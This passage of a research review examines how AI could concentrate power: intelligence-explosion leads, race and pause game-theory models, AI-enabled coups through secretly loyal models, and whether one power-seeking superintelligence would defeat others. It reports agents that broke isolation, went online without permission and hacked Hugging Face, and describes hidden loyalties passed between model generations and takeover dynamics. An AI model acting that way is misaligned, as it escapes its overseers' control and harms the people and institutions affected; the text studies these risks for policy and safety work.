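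This reply is strongest if only the leader has advanced AI. Followers with AI nearly as good could also use it to speed up their copying, and copying a finished product should usually be easier than developing one from nothing. The leader would still have reason to sell its products, and followers may learn more from those than from spying.

AI systems might not keep secrets reliably either. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an incident in which OpenAI told about 1,200 AI agents to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests. The agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Although they took information rather than leaking OpenAI's, a developer that cannot contain its AI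 systems cannot count on them to guard its discoveries.

### How a lead of months could grow

An actor could pull ahead in AI long before its economy outgrew anyone else's. Chan and colleagues focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. AI systems would find better algorithms and training methods, which would produce better AI researchers. These could run on existing chips immediately, without waiting years for new factories. The paper estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies employ thousands.

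Progress would keep accelerating only if this workforce grew fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers express this balance as a number, r. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is higher. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. A follower six months behind would then trail by as much progress as now takes five years. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, for example in cyberspace.

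Whether the leader would stay six months ahead is less clear. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the view that trade, theft and opposing coalitions would prevent any one project from dominating. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for domination after the Industrial Revolution, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. He also thought a leader's advantage was more likely to grow than shrink.

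*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the last step of the original argument, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the projects are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most discoveries are public, everyone speeds up together and the lead in time shrinks. For example, a project with 90 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals who find 30 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead once they find 300 a year.

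A leader can hold its position during an intelligence explosion only if much of its progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

Several obstacles could also prevent the explosion or cut it short. Some research tasks may resist automation, and training a leading model can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. The shortage of compute for experiments may be more serious. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models how far additional AI researchers can substitute for compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful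 experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the measured improvement in algorithms may result from growing compute, because some innovations help mainly at large scale. A leader that gained millions of AI researchers but no new chips might then progress more slowly than past trends suggest.

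In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening. They also allow that AI systems may get better at improving their scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. A leader could then get far ahead on those benchmarks but gain little economic or military power.

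Even a successful intelligence explosion would eventually reach a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) places that limit very far beyond current systems, which use roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Once the leader reached the limit, followers could catch up in software, so the leader's lasting advantage would depend on what it had built or seized in the meantime.

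### Whether the others can copy the leader's strategy

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has proposed a reason to expect shares of power to stay roughly constant. His strategy-stealing assumption is that actors with the same resources can match any strategy one of them uses to gain influence. He imagines AI systems with goals of their own controlling 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans controlling the rest. If humans divided into 99 equal groups and each copied the AI systems' best strategy, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans would keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

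Copying a rival's strategy works only if the strategy is as effective for a small actor as for a large one. Under Davidson's equation, a country with 49 units that copies everything a country with 51 does still falls behind. The assumption is more reassuring when the leader has less than half, because its rivals can then match it by acting together. Christiano himself observes that a majority can copy a minority's strategy of favouring like-minded partners, but not the reverse.

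He regards the assumption as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build highly capable AI but not make it pursue their goals, so that only those whose goals the AI happens to share benefit. Values may also change over generations, and institutions may come to pursue their own agendas. People need a habitable environment, are open to manipulation, and may find some ideologies more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to merit. AI systems with simple goals may combine more easily. He also includes the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in computer simulations, where influence might work differently.

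The remaining failures on Christiano's list apply directly to rivalry between companies or states. A group with 1 per cent might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and those who want the world to survive cannot credibly make the same threat. A reckless developer can take risks that a cautious one will not copy. An actor that devotes everything to gaining influence can outgrow others who also want to enjoy what they have. If the AI systems in his example invested their whole 1 per cent and humans invested only a tenth of their 99, the AI systems would make about 9 per cent of the total investment. An actor can also keep its methods secret so that others cannot copy them.

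### From output to domination

Producing most of the world's output would not by itself allow a country to rule the others. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects nuclear deterrence to hold after AGI. As long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, a rational government would not try to disarm a nuclear rival, because even one successful retaliatory strike could do intolerable damage. He also doubts that AGI would bring easy victories in conventional war. Germany's 1940 campaign against France was brilliant, but it could have ended with the German army surrounded. A more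 intelligent planner might have found the best gamble but been unable to remove the risk. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Even superhuman hackers might have no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from outside networks.

These arguments are more convincing for the first years of AGI than for a world where one country's economy is a hundred times larger than everyone else's. Such a country might build dozens of interceptors for every enemy missile and enough sensors to track every submarine, or move much of its industry into space. Nobody knows whether any of this would work. If it did, a rival's nuclear weapons might no longer survive a first strike or do enough damage to deter one.

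Nuclear-armed rivals that expected this would have reason to act while their weapons still worked, much as the coalitions in Niou and Ordeshook's model act early against a growing state. Chan and colleagues also warn that the prospect of an intelligence explosion could lead rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. But a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's factories might not be credible if that country had attacked nobody. Nuclear-armed states might therefore keep their independence but lose most of their influence over trade, technology and space.

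States without nuclear weapons would be more vulnerable, but defeating an army is easier than governing a country. Weisiger notes that the United States had enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. He expects people under occupation to resist even harder if they suspect that every friendly message is AI propaganda. Governing would be easier if the occupier could use robots and AI systems to police and administer the territory, because it would then need much less cooperation from residents.

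## Models of racing and pausing

An actor that expects a lead to grow into a majority has a reason to hurry, and it can do so partly by spending less time on safety. Game theorists have modelled this choice since at least 2013. They disagree about whether rivals could slow down together, mainly because they make different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be and what each side would lose by stopping.

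### Cutting safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

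If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them settle on the same level of safety:

s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The number of teams matters because a team that cuts its precautions always improves its chance of winning, but is worse off for it only if it would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, the chance that it would have won anyway is 1/n, so the more teams there are, the less each has to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

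Suppose that µ is 2, so that dropping all precautions is worth half the range of capability, and that enmity is at its maximum. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it cannot win otherwise, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. When enmity is high (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. But if enmity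 is low and capability matters little to who wins, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Later work on information is more hopeful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) as research on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. The effect probably depends on the kind of information. Knowing how close a rival is can encourage a team to cut corners, but knowing that the rival is keeping an agreement can make it safe to slow down. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make no agreements, so their result applies only to the first kind.

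### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a slowdown is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, but races if it expects the other to race. The outcome therefore depends on what each side believes about the other.

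Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organisation RAND, show how one game can turn into the other. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has some chance, x, of finishing first, but it is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

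(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if c is the larger. Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and x is a quarter. The left side is then 2, so both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 1, but they could hold each other to the baseline if it is 3.

Mutual acceleration remains a stable outcome in this model however large c is, because a single accelerating country imposes the whole cost on both. A country whose rival has already accelerated therefore adds no risk by doing the same. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

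In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. If each country must fix its pace in advance, restraint in the example with a cost of 1 requires that each earn more per round when both go slowly than it would by accelerating alone. It must earn at least 0.11 more if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50 per cent. This condition is hard to meet, since whoever releases better products first usually earns more. Restraint is easier if each country can punish the other by accelerating permanently. In that case, when AGI is remote, both countries only need to earn more when both go slowly than when both accelerate. Whether or not the countries can punish each other, a tempting prize makes restraint harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

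*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) derives the trust dilemma from the assumptions that usually motivate a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care most about survival. Rivals would then have reason to attack a country's data centres or chip factories before it finished building the system. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own builders if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so a country that raced to avoid foreign domination might create a dominant actor at home.

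To illustrate the dilemma, Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If joint restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Checks on an agreement can therefore be imperfect, and the more both sides value restraint, the less reliable the checks need to be.

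Fear of catastrophe is not enough by itself to make a state pause. In another example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent.

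The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates how risky building superintelligence must be for a joint pause to be stable. In its model, nobody gets superintelligence during a pause. If a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, two sides can hold each other to a pause only if building carries at least a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because nobody loses while both sides pause.

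The worse it is to lose the race, the more each side needs to trust the other before pausing. Suppose building carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the payoffs are 1 for winning and −9 for a catastrophe. If the payoff for losing is −1, a side should pause once it is about 44 per cent sure that the other will, but if it is −5, the side needs to be about 71 per cent sure. The decision also depends on what the people making it hope to gain personally. A commenter on the post noted that building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

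### The costs at which two rivals would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the advantage of winning, the size of the catastrophe and the gap between rivals into one model. Two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which means halting temporarily to make it as safe as possible. These are the variables:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for equal rivals |
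|---|---|---|
| Δ | How far the frontrunner is ahead | 0 |
| W | How much the winner gains over a loser who survives | 1 (winner takes all) |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.1 |
| s | Chance that the winner's system is safe | 0.85 if it raced, 1 if it paused |
| C | Cost of losing control, relative to the value of a safe win | varies |

A state's expected payoff is

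P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

where r is the rival's level of safety. A safe winner gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, but both lose C if the winner's system escapes control. If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as gaining 0.15 on it. Equal rivals each win half the time if they choose alike, but a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time.

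The payoffs for one of two equal rivals show how its best choice changes as C rises:

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When the cost is below about 1.6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. Above about 8.9, pausing is always the better choice and both states pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Between these figures is the world they call Trust, where each state does best by matching the other. The confidence a state needs in order to pause falls quickly there as the cost rises. At a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it is about 79 per cent sure that its rival will, but at 5 it needs to be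 only about 20 per cent sure.

Both thresholds fall if there is less to win. When W is 0.7 instead of 1, a joint pause becomes possible at a cost of about 0.8, and at costs above about 5.9 both states pause without needing trust. More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, because it makes a small gain in speed less decisive. If σ doubles to 0.2 while W stays at 1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

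The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2, which means the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states chose the same policy. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses anyway and the laggard races, while at higher costs both pause.

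Roussel and colleagues say rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched, but their formulas only partly support this. Exactly equal rivals can sustain a joint pause once the cost reaches 1.6. With a gap of 0.2, the cost must reach 3.6, because the laggard gives up so little by racing. However, equal rivals need to trust each other until the cost reaches 8.9, while rivals with the 0.2 gap don't need trust above 3.6, because the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does and the laggard knows it.

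The pause in this model also differs from a usual moratorium because somebody still builds superintelligence and wins, only safely. It protects everyone from a catastrophe but does nothing to keep power spread out. If W is 1, the loser of a joint pause is as fully dominated as the loser of a safe race.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues based on expert surveys they acknowledge are uncertain. In their model, this number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains. At a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds for equal rivals are about 2.9 and 5.2. At 30 per cent, they are about 0.6 and 21. If dangerous shortcuts gained little speed, pausing would be easier than any of these figures suggest.

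The model has only two players, who each choose once between two options. Real governments could keep developing AI with more safeguards, or revise their policy as they learn more. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), for instance, proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the race, rather than try to win it or restrict its pace. Governments also face elections and internal rivalries that may favour short-term choices, and they act on the cost they perceive, which may differ between them. Roussel and colleagues believe that perceived cost is rising, but they don't estimate where any government now stands on their scale. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

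### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing in detail before arguing against it. The case assumes that someone can build AGI soon and that sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage. An authoritarian state with that advantage could end free elections and impose its rule permanently. The case also assumes that other states are racing already or probably will. On these assumptions, if one country stops alone, someone else will still build AGI and decide what to do with it.

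A victim of a nuclear attack can retaliate, but a state that loses the race to superintelligence might not be able to, because the winner could already have power over it by the time it starts building its own. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, says "there is no pause button" and thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce. If he is right about enforcement, nobody could safely rely on joint restraint, even if it would be better.

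Advocates of racing can also accept that AGI is dangerous. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, both as objects to study and as research assistants. In that case, a slowdown would delay safety work as well as cures for diseases and other benefits. And as Bostrom argued, a careful developer with a long lead has time to stop for tests, so moving fast now might allow more caution later. If AI systems begin to accelerate AI research, developers may have little time to gain that lead.

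Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this position as a game in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. They then argue that two of the numbers are wrong.

They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Advocates of racing mostly expect technical research to prevent an AI takeover, but such research would not stop the owner of an obedient AGI from misusing it, a frightened rival from starting a preventive war, or competition from pushing people to gradually hand control to AI systems. AI might also locate the missiles and submarines that states rely on to deter attack, which would leave nervous governments less time to decide whether a warning was real. A race allows little of the time and openness needed for laws, treaties and institutions that could reduce such risks.

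Racing also undermines the safety research it relies on. Much of that research tries to detect when a system is too dangerous to develop further or release, which helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI progress doubles in speed, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. So even if safety work needs advanced AI, that isn't a reason to race, as long as slower development eventually produces the same systems.

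Their second change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A system slightly better than a rival's may not be enough for domination, and a large lead is hard to keep. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, well short of what would stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might still produce a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems and therefore fail to dominate.

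With the revised numbers, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, as long as its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore strictly correct that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than holding back. If the rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. For restraint to be the better choice, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back would have to fall below 3.

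Their case therefore depends heavily on their other arguments. They argue that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so expecting a race can help bring one about. In 2025 they did not think a race between states had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were available to download. They also think that cooperation, and perhaps threats of sabotage, could make racing less attractive to a rival. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, which is the situation many advocates of racing believe they are in.

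Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both accept that a state might be in serious danger if it stopped alone. They disagree mainly about whether a rival's behaviour is fixed or depends on what the state itself does. No general model can settle that question, because it is about particular governments.

### How the number of racers matters

Spreading AI resources among more actors makes it harder for any one of them to hold a majority, but in most race models it also makes restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in every row of the table above. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would leave less room for a moratorium, though they haven't modelled this. Drawing on earlier game theory, Dasdan (2025) similarly argues in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that each actor's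 restraint achieves less in a larger group, while the temptation to abandon it stays the same.

Trust is also harder to maintain with more rivals. Suppose each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause. The chance that the pause holds is 90 per cent with one rival, 66 per cent with four and 39 per cent with nine. If a state should join only when it is at least 79 per cent sure that nobody else will cheat, it can join with two such rivals but not three.

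Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number, but merging is also the quickest way to form a majority.

This conflict is weaker if the additional actors don't race. When capabilities are public, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its precautions because the second-placed team is close behind. An actor that is far behind, or that makes chips or owns data centres but builds no leading models, doesn't narrow the gap between the top two teams. It can still help prevent a majority, as even the smallest player did in the five-player coalition example. A world with many holders of AI resources but few leading developers might therefore do reasonably well at both preventing domination and limiting the pressure to cut precautions, provided the holders stay independent of the developers.

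More racers also do less harm if losing becomes less frightening. In the formula s = µ / (e × n), going from two teams to four has no effect on safety if enmity also halves. Spreading power might reduce the stakes, because a winner would gain less if the others could still resist it together. In Roussel and colleagues' model, W would then be lower and a pause easier to sustain. None of these models shows whether this benefit would outweigh the harm of having more racers, because the stakes and the number of racers are separate inputs in all of them.

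More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. But if the teams could see one another's capabilities, the same increase in teams would raise the chance of disaster from about 10 to 22 per cent.

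## Analyses of how power could concentrate despite many actors

Race models treat each company or state as a single decision-maker, so they cannot show what happens if a few people take control of a company or state from within. Other researchers have studied this by assuming a future AI capability and reasoning step by step about how somebody might use it. This method can reveal routes to dominance that counting actors would not, but it gives little idea of how likely anyone is to take them.

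### Seizing power from inside

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. It does not assume that one company is far ahead, or that AI systems reliably pursue the goals their builders intend. A leader might stage a coup using systems that only seem obedient, then lose power to them.

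Even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems that put the leader's orders above everyone else's would no longer face such resistance. This could happen without anyone plotting it. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first if they conflict. This is hard to settle in advance, because in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and commanders may not want machines that judge for themselves.

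Someone could also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to do this. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, the chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until systems with that loyalty controlled military equipment. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But when Forethought published its report, such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and building it took so much technical work that a company could hardly have hidden the project from its own staff. Nobody knows whether detection will keep pace as deception improves, and auditors would be at a particular disadvantage if the company's AI were much better than theirs.

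The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier. Within each of them, executives may restrict access to dangerous capabilities for good reasons but exempt themselves. Many employees now need the best models to do their jobs. If AI systems took over those jobs, perhaps only the most senior people would still have access.

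Forethought describes four ways to turn these advantages into military force. A head of state could give orders to armed robots that obey them even when the orders are illegal. A developer could activate loyalties hidden in the military's AI systems. Someone with superior hacking ability could take over these systems, which would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and they shared the same weaknesses. These three routes require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous AI widely. A company or official could also secretly build a new force, which wouldn't require this. In Forethought's example, a company automates its research and factories and becomes enormously rich. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive has its robots make an army of tiny drones.

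None of these plans requires defeating a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters needed only a few battalions because they could keep other units from intervening. AI might help plotters hold those units back even without robot soldiers. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could have every copy report that the coup already had broad support. A head of state could take a slower route, using AI to win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and find legal ways around the courts.

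### Why a balance between organisations is not enough

Suppose two states each hold half of the world's AI resources, so neither can overrule the other. If a small group seized power in each state, the balance between the states would not change, but a handful of people would control both states and their AI resources.

A balance between companies can fail in a similar way. If five companies have equal resources but the army buys its robots from only one, an executive at that company might seize the government with far less than a majority of the world's chips. A head of state might not need to favour any company if the systems from all five would follow the same illegal order. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when there is a single leading developer, but still serious when there are several. If a coup took place in the country that leads in AI, and that country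 later outgrew the rest of the world, the people who had seized power would dominate other countries too.

Having several developers is still useful, because many of Forethought's proposed safeguards depend on it. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one supplier, and independent experts with comparable AI systems could look for hidden loyalties in a developer's models, training data and code. Forethought also wants developers to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone hide a loyalty. Under its proposals, security rules would bind senior executives as well as junior staff, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Legislators and oversight bodies would get access to AI good enough to check the executive branch.

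A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many potential usurpers are probably opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Some safeguards, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government, also can't be removed without another party's consent. This answer seems reasonable for an ambitious executive or general, but it is less convincing for a popular head of state in an emergency, who may be able to change the law or pressure the company.

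### One Western project or several

Some proposals would merge the leading AI projects in the United States and its allies into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the organisation calls a rough research note, compares this with keeping several projects.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. But the safety gain might be modest, because a government could also regulate several projects, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and they may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

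The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could increase the American lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips, steal more aggressively or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had created the project to beat China could find it politically difficult to pause.

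Security involves a similar trade-off. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined. Forethought therefore thinks centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

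Centralising would more clearly weaken the checks on AI projects. When there are several projects, each has rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct, and each has to sell good systems to outsiders or lose customers. A single project would face neither pressure and would probably work more closely with the government. A law could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could repeal that law more easily than it could create a competitor. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it stresses that the overall answer is very unclear.

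These checks work only if the projects remain independent. Three companies could secretly agree on what to hide from regulators or which customers to refuse, and would then act as one without merging. Such an agreement is easier to reach and monitor among three companies than among thirty. Cooperation on safety carries some of the same risk, because companies that can agree to delay a dangerous system may also be able to agree to keep newcomers out.

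### Many developers or one leading state

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, explores eight possible futures. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States gains power while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development by multiple actors.

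The first two scenarios show why people who want to spread power may disagree about policy. Decentralised development might prevent American dominance without protecting the citizens of any country from their own government. A centralised American project could concentrate power both within the United States and internationally. "The Corked Bottle" offers more hope for a joint halt, but the halt comes only after a serious accident.

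These scenarios are possibilities to plan for, and a government would need other evidence to judge how likely they are. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that researchers have done comparatively little rigorous work on how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

### When the contenders are AI systems

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that seek power for themselves. They ask whether one superintelligence would defeat all the others or several would survive, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first powerful system attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

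attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how much later the second system began development. The time the systems take to become powerful does not affect the lag, as long as it is the same for both.

The first system is therefore certain to win if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, however close the race was. It is also certain to win if the lag between it and the next system is longer than the attack time, however quick the defence is. Suppose the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3. Even with some uncertainty in these numbers, the first system almost certainly wins. With a lag of about 15 days and an attack time of about 30, its chance of winning falls to roughly 0.3 per cent.

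Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think both situations are fairly likely. In computer security, an attacker needs only one weakness the defender has missed, so attackers tend to have the advantage when neither side invests much. With larger investments, a defender may find most of the weaknesses, and the advantage can shift.

They suggest that limiting AI systems' access to resources could help defenders. The first two rows below follow their example, in which scarcity makes both attacks and defences take 50% longer. The last row adds the possibility that scarcity also increases the lag by 50%.

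| Situation | Attack ready | Defence ready | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal resources, lag of 51 days | Day 100 | Day 101 | One |
| Scarce resources, same lag | Day 150 | Day 126 | Two |
| Scarce resources, lag of 76.5 days | Day 150 | Day 151.5 | One |

In this model, a slowdown helps keep power spread out only if it delays attacks by more than it lengthens the leader's head start. Stretching every stage equally doesn't help. Developers could also prepare defences before any system is capable of a decisive attack, for instance by using AI to find and repair weaknesses.

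In a fuller version of the model, a system attacks only if it expects to gain. If victory is worth 10 to it, leaving its rival alone 6 and a failed attack 0, it should attack when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack is instead worth −10, because others would retaliate or stop trading with it, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since someone else may strike first. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability.

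More rivals also make it harder for any one system to win. If a system has to defeat five rivals, and each attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, it defeats all five only 59 per cent of the time.

The model excludes bargaining. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, threatened states can survive by ceding resources to the strongest state. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this would not work here, because the leading system would still gain by attacking after it received the resources. If trade between the systems were valuable enough, the leader might keep a bargain, and several systems would be more likely to survive. On the other hand, the model assumes that a completed defence works permanently, whereas real defenders have to keep finding new weaknesses.

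Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would probably be allies, and people could form coalitions with others. But people might also die in wars between the systems, and encouraging more AGI projects to shorten the lag between them would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems.

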